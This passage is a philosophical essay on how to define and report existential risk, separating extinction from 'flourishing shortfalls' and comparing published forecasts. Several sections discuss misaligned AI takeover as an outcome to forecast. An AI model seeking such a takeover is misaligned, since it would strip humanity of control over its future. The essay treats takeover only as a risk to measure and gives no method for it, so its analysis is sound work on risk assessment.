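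Cotton-Barratt also thinks that Maxipok can rely on a weaker form of Dichotomy. On his version, most possible lock-ins that would predictably make the long-run future worse would leave it less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been, and so would be existential catastrophes themselves. He allows for exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

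If Cotton-Barratt is right, the choice of threshold matters much less. Suppose that nine in ten harmful lock-ins would destroy 95% of the future's value and the tenth would destroy 30%. A tally with a 90% threshold would leave out the mild lock-ins, and with them only about 3% of the expected loss. If half of all harmful lock-ins were mild, it would omit 24%. Cotton-Barratt says he finds his version intuitively appealing but doesn't argue for it, and nobody has a list of possible lock-ins that would show what proportion are mild.

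But his defence of Maxipok gives little support for keeping shortfalls off the list. It implies that most shortfalls caused by lock-in are so severe that the standard definitions already include them. It also uses another baseline, the future without the lock-in, which might differ from both the future we now expect and the best one we could achieve.

### Whose idea of a good future

Nobody needs a theory of value to tell whether a species has died out. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore advise people to use the term "extinction risk" whenever it will do, since everyone understands it. Both suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition of existential catastrophe, with no evaluative terms, might have advantages. Scientists often discourage explicit talk of good and bad, so such a definition could make it easier for them to discuss the subject. Disagreements about values would also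 affect it differently than they affect an evaluative definition.

Greaves isn't persuaded. She thinks the concept can stay evaluative and help us choose which events to study, and that researchers can then analyse those events without further moral argument. No existing definition is purely descriptive anyway, except those that mention only extinction.

Cremer and Kemp want to separate extinction more sharply from shortfalls in flourishing. They argue that the field has been dominated by a "techno-utopian approach" that combines total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and transhumanism (the view that it would be valuable to explore forms of life beyond the human). They see all three in Bostrom's definition. If people lived sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress, his scheme would classify that as an existential catastrophe alongside nuclear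 extinction, a comparison many people would find baffling.

Cremer and Kemp think more neutral wording doesn't solve the problem. Ord's definition refers only to humanity's potential, and he leaves the content of that potential to a "Long Reflection", a collective discussion that would begin once we had made ourselves safe. But we can't tell whether our potential is safe until we know what it is. Someone who sees our potential in overcoming biological limits will regard slower technological progress as a risk, while someone who fears the technology will regard faster progress as one. Ord could reply that some events, such as an asteroid strike, would eliminate almost every future that anybody wants. Cremer and Kemp accept this for extinction, but think there is little agreement about other outcomes.

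Cremer and Kemp also doubt that the dominant values are widely shared. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and total utilitarians are a smaller group. They acknowledge that an unpopular view may be correct, but argue that a few researchers shouldn't build it into estimates that affect everyone, especially when readers can't tell they have done so.

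As a remedy, Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the subject into four fields: two empirical ones, on the causes of extinction and the causes of global catastrophe, and two ethical ones, on how bad extinction would be and which kinds of society are desirable. They note that journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction. A separate figure for extinction would make that mistake much less likely.

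A practical argument supports the same separation. Rival governments can agree to prevent an engineered pandemic without agreeing about religion, democracy or digital minds. They would find it far harder to cooperate on improving the values of future civilisation, since each would suspect the others of promoting their own. This is a good reason to keep extinction separate in public statements and treaties, but it does not affect how bad a shortfall would be.

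Forecasters can also describe some shortfalls in fairly neutral terms. For example, they could estimate the chance that one unelected government will rule the whole world for at least a thousand years, or that most minds will be digital and have no legal rights. Greaves describes the general method of replacing evaluative language with a description of the cases you think matter most. You still rely on your values to choose the description, but others can check the forecast without sharing those values. Cremer and Kemp similarly propose starting with dystopias that most theories of value would reject.

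This reply works well for tyranny and mass suffering but not for the common-sense utopia, because most readers would see nothing wrong with that world from a neutral description of it. They would have to accept a particular theory, such as totalism, before they could see a loss.

### Extinction and its own disputes

Defining extinction risk also involves some of these choices. Greaves points out that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so we worry about premature extinction. Calling extinction premature requires some idea of how long we might have lasted. It also wouldn't necessarily be a disaster if *Homo sapiens* evolved into another species, or if AI successors replaced us, as long as their lives were as good as ours. Whether to count human extinction or only total extinction therefore depends partly on what we value.

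People also disagree about how bad extinction would be. On person-affecting views, most of the loss doesn't count. Those who give much more weight to suffering than to happiness may doubt that extinction would be bad at all, since the future could contain a lot of both. Others think humans harm animals so much that the world would be better without us.

Greaves's formula gives strange results for these pessimists. Suppose someone expects the future to have a value of −10, compared with 0 for extinction, and sets α at 50%. The right side of the inequality is then −5. An event that makes no difference to the future removes 0, which is more than −5, so it qualifies as an existential catastrophe. Extinction removes −10, which is less than −5, so it doesn't. Greaves is aware that her definition works only if extinction is very bad, and says that anyone who denies this needs a different benchmark.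 Such a person might still regard a permanent global tyranny as a catastrophe.

However, a pessimist and a totalist can agree that the chance of extinction this century is 1%, even if only one of them is alarmed by it. They can't agree on the chance of a 90% shortfall until they agree on what a full-value future would contain. Disputes about extinction concern how bad it would be, so they support joint ranking less than they first appear to.

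One of these disputes starts from assumptions that many longtermists share. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, accepts for the sake of argument that the value of a future is its total pleasure minus its total pain. He then asks what a person who dislikes risk should do. In his example, a birdwatcher named Sheila can visit one reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second offers 50 on average, but choosing the first seems reasonable.

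Standard expected utility theory can't explain why Sheila takes a guaranteed 49 species over an even chance of 100 if each new species is worth the same to her. Pettigrew uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability and good outcomes less. In one version, the weight of the best outcome is its probability raised to the power 1.5. The even chance of 100 species then has a weight of about 0.35, so Sheila values the gamble at about 35 species, less than the guaranteed 49.

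Pettigrew applies this to four futures, measured in years of extremely happy human life.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in a million |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^13 | nearly all the rest |
| Extinction within a century | 10^6 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in a billion |

He imagines a charity that tries to secure a long and happy future. A donation makes extinction less likely, but preventing extinction sometimes leads to a long miserable future instead. The donation adds three times as much probability to the happy future as to the miserable one. The two futures are equally far from zero in value, so donating is the better choice under expected utility theory.

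With the power of 1.5, the long happy future gets a weight of one in a billion, a thousandth of its probability. The long miserable future gets a weight of 1.5 times its probability. The misery the donation adds then outweighs the happiness it adds by more than 300 to 1. Pettigrew concludes that a moderately risk-averse donor should instead support a charity that works for a peaceful end to humanity.

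Pettigrew extends the conclusion to donors who don't mind risk. Suppose the leader of eight roped climbers must decide whether to attempt a dangerous section and can't consult the others. If three of them would rather turn back than risk serious injury, Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, even though five would go on. He argues that when a choice could seriously harm other people, we should give extra weight to the most cautious among them. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too.

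Pettigrew doesn't offer this argument as definitive and describes several ways to resist it. Art and science might make a happy future better without making a miserable one worse. Or we could reject Buchak's theory. If Sheila faced two such choices on successive days, and the second gamble paid off exactly when the first failed, gambling both times would guarantee her 100 species, while taking the safe option twice would give her only 98. Pettigrew answers that if she knew about both choices in advance, she should gamble according to the theory.

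The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that by preventing extinction, the charity also makes the long miserable future more likely. If it didn't, even a very cautious donor should support it. A charity that made misery less likely would be better still. Pettigrew's case for extinction therefore depends on how a surviving civilisation would turn out, which people also have to estimate to measure a shortfall.

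## Adding extinction and shortfalls into one number

If forecasters agreed on a baseline, a threshold and a theory of value, they could say whether a given future was a shortfall. They would still have to decide whether to add the probability of a shortfall to the probability of extinction. The objection is that extinction either happens or doesn't, while a shortfall comes in degrees and has a probability only once forecasters have set a threshold. If they add the two probabilities, nobody can tell from the total what they expect to happen.

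### Four forecasters

Suppose four people make the following forecasts, with losses measured from the best feasible future.

- A gives a 10% chance to extinction.
- B gives a 1% chance to extinction and a 9% chance to a future that loses 95% of its value.
- C gives a 1% chance to extinction and a 9% chance to a future that loses 50% of its value.
- D gives a 1% chance to extinction and expects every future in which civilisation survives to lose 90% of its value.

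A, B and C otherwise expect the best feasible future. This assumption is unrealistic, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. In the table, a "catastrophe" is extinction or any other loss of at least 90%.

| Forecaster | Chance of extinction | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 1% | 10% | 9.55% |
| C | 1% | 1% | 5.5% |
| D | 1% | 100% | 90.1% |

A and B report the same total and have almost the same expected loss, but they disagree in a way that someone who saw only the totals would miss. A thinks everyone might die. B thinks people will almost certainly survive but might end up in a nearly worthless world, perhaps under a permanent tyranny. A might therefore welcome a world government powerful enough to stop engineered pandemics, while B might fear that government more than the pandemics.

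B and C differ only in how bad they expect the second outcome to be. As a result, B puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and C puts it at 1%, although C's expected loss is still more than half of B's.

D's total is 100%, so it can't be used to tell one danger from another. If a new virus raised the chance of extinction from 1% to 5%, the total would stay at 100%. If D expected surviving futures to lose 89% instead of 90%, the total would be 1% before the virus and 5% after it. If D measured losses from what we now expect, as Greaves prefers, the shortfall D already expects would no longer count, and the total before the virus would again be 1%.

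The virus does raise expected loss, but only from 90.1% to 90.5%. The increase looks negligible because D already thinks most of the possible value is out of reach. D expects the future to be worth 9.9% of the best feasible one, and the virus removes about 4% of that. For someone who works on preventing pandemics, the fivefold increase in the chance of extinction is much more informative.

D's view resembles the main example in the Surviving and Flourishing model, where F is 10%. But F is an average. If one surviving future in ten were the best feasible one and the rest were worthless, F would still be 10% and D's expected loss would still be 90.1%, but the chance of catastrophe would fall from 100% to 90.1%. So you can't work out the chance of catastrophe at a given threshold from a forecaster's S and F alone.

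### Overlapping futures and different dates

Adding the probabilities of two events that might both happen overstates the chance that at least one of them will. Bostrom's method of adding up every way of failing therefore works only if each future fails in at most one way. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a dictatorship permanently spoils the future and, independently, a 10% chance that humanity dies out within a thousand years. The sum is 30%, but the chance that at least one of these happens is 28%, because there is a 2% chance of both. Forecasters can avoid this double counting by assigning each future to a single category.

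The two parts of a total may also cover different periods. Most published extinction figures concern roughly the next hundred years, whereas the loss from a shortfall builds up for as long as civilisation lasts. A forecaster can date a shortfall by when it becomes almost impossible to avoid, so "a shortfall by 2100" means lock-in by 2100. This works for a dictatorship, but not for D if D thinks civilisation was always heading for a 90% loss. D's total then combines a forecast about the coming decades with a judgement about the whole future.

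### What published estimates count

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament reported extinction separately. From June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters estimated risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. For AI, the organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100.

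| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Every extinction in this table is also a catastrophe, so adding 20% and 6% would count extinction twice. Subtracting 6% from 20% suggests the experts gave about a 14% chance to a catastrophe that leaves survivors. This is approximate, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

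These catastrophes are not flourishing shortfalls. An AI disaster that killed 15% of people would count as a catastrophe even if civilisation fully recovered within a century, but an AI takeover that killed no one wouldn't, however long it lasted. The tournament therefore produced a clearly defined figure for extinction but no estimate of how likely humanity is to survive into a disappointing future.

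A clear definition doesn't make a forecast reliable. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with incentives for sharing good arguments, hardly moved experts and superforecasters towards each other's views. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was. Recruitment may explain some of the gap, since about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

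The way researchers ask the question can matter even more. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cited a public survey in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller for the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or already had considered views. The commenter replied that even three orders of magnitude would change the results enormously. Nobody in the exchange knew how large the effect would be for the participants.

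Even when extinction figures are this uncertain, adding a shortfall to them can hide disagreement about extinction. The experts' median for extinction is 6%, and the superforecasters' is 1%. If both groups added a 50% chance of a severe shortfall, their totals would be 56% and 51%, and they would seem to nearly agree.

Other well-known estimates use broader definitions. Ord's figure for the next century, about one in six, includes unrecoverable dystopias as well as extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) combined human extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" in its survey questions. The next table lists these estimates with others that people often compare them to.

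| Source of estimate | Period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Next 100 years | about 16% | Extinction, unrecoverable collapse or dystopia |
| Survey of risk experts, 2008 | By 2100 | 19% | Extinction |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website | This century | about 4% | Extinction |
| Tournament experts | By 2100 | 6% | Extinction |
| Tournament superforecasters | By 2100 | 1% | Extinction |
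| AI researchers | Depends on the question | 5% or 10% | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI |

### Estimates that change meaning

In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill cites extinction risk estimates of about 4% from Metaculus and 1% from superforecasters, then Ord's 16% estimate of total existential risk. He italicises the word "extinction" to mark the difference. An automated summary on the Effective Altruism Forum combined the three figures into a 1–16% risk of extinction this century. It also described the shortfall as 36 times as large a loss as extinction risk, but MacAskill compared the shortfall with the risk of not surviving, which is broader than extinction in his model.

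Human experts blur the same distinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), quotes Bostrom's broad definition of existential risk but says he may use "existential" and "extinction" interchangeably because his review covers only scenarios related to extinction. He then describes Ord's one-in-ten estimate for unaligned AI as a likelihood of extinction, and calls Ord's overall estimate of one in six similar to the 19% from the 2008 survey.

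Ord's figure is close to the 2008 survey's 19%, but his covers all existential catastrophes and the survey's covers only extinction. Since every extinction is an existential catastrophe, the experts surveyed would presumably have given at least 19% to the broader category, and more if they thought a permanent dystopia was at all likely. They were therefore more pessimistic than Ord, although the similar figures could be mistaken for independent support for each other.

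A comment on the tournament results compares the superforecasters' estimates with Ord's. The superforecasters thought nuclear war (0.074%) was 7.4 times as likely as an engineered pathogen (0.01%) to cause extinction. Ord thought nuclear war (0.1%) was only about a thirtieth as likely as an engineered pandemic (about 3.3%) to cause an existential catastrophe. Some of this difference could come from the definitions, because an existential catastrophe includes a permanent collapse that leaves survivors, which a pandemic might cause.

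Different definitions can't explain much of the disagreement about nuclear war. The tournament's experts gave a 0.55% chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100, more than five times Ord's figure for all existential catastrophes from nuclear war over a slightly longer period. Extinction should be less likely, since it is only one kind of existential catastrophe. The one exception is that the tournament would count a population of 4,000 as extinct, while Ord wouldn't call that an existential catastrophe if the population recovered. People can't tell a real disagreement like this from a difference in wording unless they keep extinction separate from the broader category.

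*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) documents similar confusion in arguments about AI. Aidan Gomez, who criticises the focus on existential risk, treats "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" as the same thing. Yoshua Bengio, who is worried about AI, seems to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. The paper proposes that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of human extinction.

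Restricting "existential risk" to extinction would make new estimates easier to understand but old ones easier to misread. Anyone who learned the new meaning and then found Ord's one-in-six estimate would mistake it for the chance of extinction, as journalists already do. Using "extinction risk" for extinction, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend, solves the problem without changing what existing figures mean.

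### A footnote in the 2025 debate

The Effective Altruism Forum's 2025 debate shows how much a definition can change the question. Users voted, on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, on whether extra effort would do more good by reducing "the chance of our extinction" or by increasing "the value of futures where we survive". In the launch post, *Announcing* (2025), the organiser told voters to consider where the next talented person or funder without a preference would do the most good.

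A footnote defined "our" as all Earth-originating intelligent life. If AI systems killed every human and built their own civilisation, this wouldn't count as extinction, so preventing it would count as increasing the value of futures where "we" survive. Preventing permanent dictatorships and other irreversibly bad futures would count the same way. The debate therefore contrasted total extinction with almost everything else longtermists worry about.

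MacAskill warned on the forum's overview page, *existential choices debate week*, that the term would confuse people. Under the definition, someone whose top priority was stopping a superintelligence from killing all humans should vote for better futures. Most AI safety work has that kind of aim, so he expected few people who understood the question to vote for reducing extinction.

The *Discussion Thread* supports his point. One participant thought the footnote completely changed the statement's ordinary meaning, so they ignored it and voted fairly strongly for extinction work. Another thought AI risk deserved the most attention and voted for better futures because nearly all of that risk fell under that heading. A third wondered whether the second had read the scale backwards. Someone else leaned towards better futures because existential risk is broader than extinction, but would have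 leaned the other way if the question had contrasted "existential" risk with thriving.

One commenter on the launch post guessed that about a third of misaligned AI takeovers would kill nearly all humans within a century. Suppose a forecaster accepts that fraction and thinks a civilisation run by misaligned AI would be worthless. If they put the chance of a takeover at 15% and add a separate 1% chance of total extinction, they should report a 1% chance of total extinction, a 6% chance of human extinction and a 16% chance of existential catastrophe. The same beliefs could therefore produce both ends of the automated summary's 1–16% range.

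The organiser acknowledged the problem and, as a compromise, suggested counting replacement by conscious, morally valuable AI systems as survival and replacement by unconscious ones as extinction. A participant objected that people might then never agree on what counted as extinction, and asked what would happen if one small part of an otherwise worthless AI system had some moral value. The objection is good because the compromise would make the definition of extinction depend on the same disputed judgements as the definition of a shortfall.

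One participant made a more promising suggestion, using four aims that MacAskill had listed: ensuring that Earth-originating life has a future, making human-controlled futures more likely, improving human-controlled futures, and improving AI-controlled ones. The participant proposed comparing the first two with the last two. Preventing an AI takeover would then be grouped with preventing extinction, as many voters had expected, and nobody would first have to decide whether AI systems are conscious.

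The final vote, which the organiser published in *Best of* (2025), is hard to interpret because some people voted on total extinction and others on human extinction. Voters' estimates of the risk also varied widely. One thought total extinction this century was far less than 1% likely, another put it at around 1%, and a third gave more than a 50% chance of extinction within five years unless people acted to prevent it. The third wanted a short survey of these background assumptions, including whether AI successors would matter morally, because in their view the votes meant little without this information.

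### What an extinction figure leaves out

Defenders of mixed totals can reply that reporting extinction alone is misleading too. B, C and D all give extinction a 1% chance, but their expected losses are 9.55%, 5.5% and 90.1%. Someone who saw only the extinction figures would think they were equally optimistic.

Reporting only the risk of extinction can also make a policy look much better than it is. Suppose the world begins as A describes, with a 10% chance of extinction. A new global authority reduces that chance to 1% but creates a 9% chance of a permanent tyranny that loses 95% of the future's value, which leaves the world as B describes. The chance of extinction has fallen by nine tenths, but the expected loss has fallen only from 10% to 9.55%. The mixed total, which counts any loss of at least 90% of the future's value, stays at 10%, so in this case it reflects the policy's effect more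 accurately.

The same problem arises with AI takeover. For the forecaster in the last example, a figure for human extinction leaves out two thirds of the takeover risk, and a figure for total extinction leaves out all of it. The commenter who supplied the one-third estimate considered a misaligned takeover worse than the destruction of all life on Earth, partly because aliens with better values might settle the space that the AI would otherwise take. On that ranking, an extinction figure omits the worse outcome.

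*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a permanent loss of human agency would also take away people's capacity to shape their future, so a probability of extinction can't be the only measure. This is right, but it isn't a reason to combine extinction and shortfalls into one number. A death rate is useful even though it leaves out injuries, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of all harm, and statisticians can report injuries separately.

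Some people doubt that separating extinction from flourishing shortfalls has any practical use. A contributor quoted in *existential choices debate week* argued that few projects would predictably affect only one of the two problems, and that most work on existential risk both makes extinction less likely and improves the future. They also worried that debating the trade-off in public would make effective altruists seem out of touch. A commenter on the launch post similarly compared preventing an AI takeover to avoiding a serious car crash, which could kill you or leave you badly injured.

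These arguments are persuasive about how to organise the work, but less so about how to report the risks. Brakes prevent both deaths and injuries, but road safety researchers still count the two separately because some changes prevent deaths while causing more injuries. The global authority in the example similarly replaces one danger with another, which a combined figure would not show.

### Better ways to report both losses

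The simplest remedy is to state the threshold. If B and C both explain that they count only losses of at least 90%, readers will know why their totals differ. But readers still can't tell how much of B's 10% is extinction risk, and C's 1% leaves out most of C's expected loss. Reporting totals at two thresholds helps a little. With a 50% threshold, C's total rises to 10%, so readers can infer that C gives a 9% chance to a loss between 50% and 90%.

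A fuller remedy is to publish a distribution over the value of the future. The next table shows such distributions for the four forecasters, where 100% is the value of the best feasible future.

| Value of the future | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, because of extinction | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Above zero, up to 10% | 0% | 9% | 0% | 99% |
| Above 10%, up to 50% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
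| Above 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0% |

No two columns are the same, and readers can apply whichever of the table's thresholds they prefer. A full distribution also determines the expected loss. If V is the value of the future on a scale from 0 to 1, then

expected loss = ∫₀¹ P(V ≤ x) dx.

P(V ≤ x) is the chance that the future loses at least 1 − x of its value. This is the chance of catastrophe if we set the threshold for catastrophe at a loss of 1 − x. The expected loss is the average of this chance over every possible threshold. For C, the chance is 10% at thresholds up to 50% and 1% at higher ones, so the expected loss is 5.5%. Someone who can't decide where to put the threshold could reasonably use this average.

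However, a distribution over value requires forecasters to put a number on how good each kind of future would be, so readers couldn't tell whether forecasters disagreed about morality or about facts.

Expected loss on its own has this problem too, and it also loses information about severity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* writes it as

E[L] = P(E) × E[L | E],

where L is the loss, E is a specified event, and the last factor is the average loss if E happens. This works as it stands only if nothing is lost unless E happens, so any loss outside E has to be added. If E is a catastrophe at the 90% threshold, the formula gives 10% × 95.5% for B, which is the full 9.55%. For C it gives only 1%, and the other 4.5 percentage points come from the milder shortfall outside E. As the paper emphasises, the equation separates likelihood from severity but doesn't supply a value for either.

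Expected loss is still the best of these measures for deciding how much a danger matters, because it counts each loss in proportion to its size. It can also count futures worse than extinction as larger losses, while a probability of catastrophe counts all catastrophes equally. If extinction is a 100% loss, a future as bad as the best feasible one is good is a 200% loss, so a 5% chance of it adds as much to the expected loss as a 10% chance of extinction.

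Separate columns are better than a single total for publishing forecasts, provided that each column is defined by what happens and not by how good or bad it is. A forecaster might give one probability to total extinction, another to an AI takeover that kills all humans, a third to a takeover that leaves some alive, and a fourth to a human dictatorship that lasts at least a thousand years. The forecaster has to give a date for each and state whether any of them overlap. Readers can then decide for themselves how good or bad each outcome would be.

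The forecaster gave 1% to total extinction, 5% to a takeover that kills everyone and 10% to one that doesn't, and readers with different needs can use these estimates without asking for new ones. A reader who thinks any AI-run civilisation would be worthless gets an expected loss of 16% from these outcomes. A reader who thinks it would be worth half as much as the best feasible future gets 8.5%. Someone writing a pandemic treaty or a news report about extinction can instead use the 6% for human extinction.

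Columns help least with a default shortfall like D's, which has no distinct event to describe and might not look like a loss in neutral terms. D could put the shortfall in a separate estimate of F and state the theory of value and the baseline beside it. Readers who reject the theory could then ignore that estimate and still use D's 1% for extinction.
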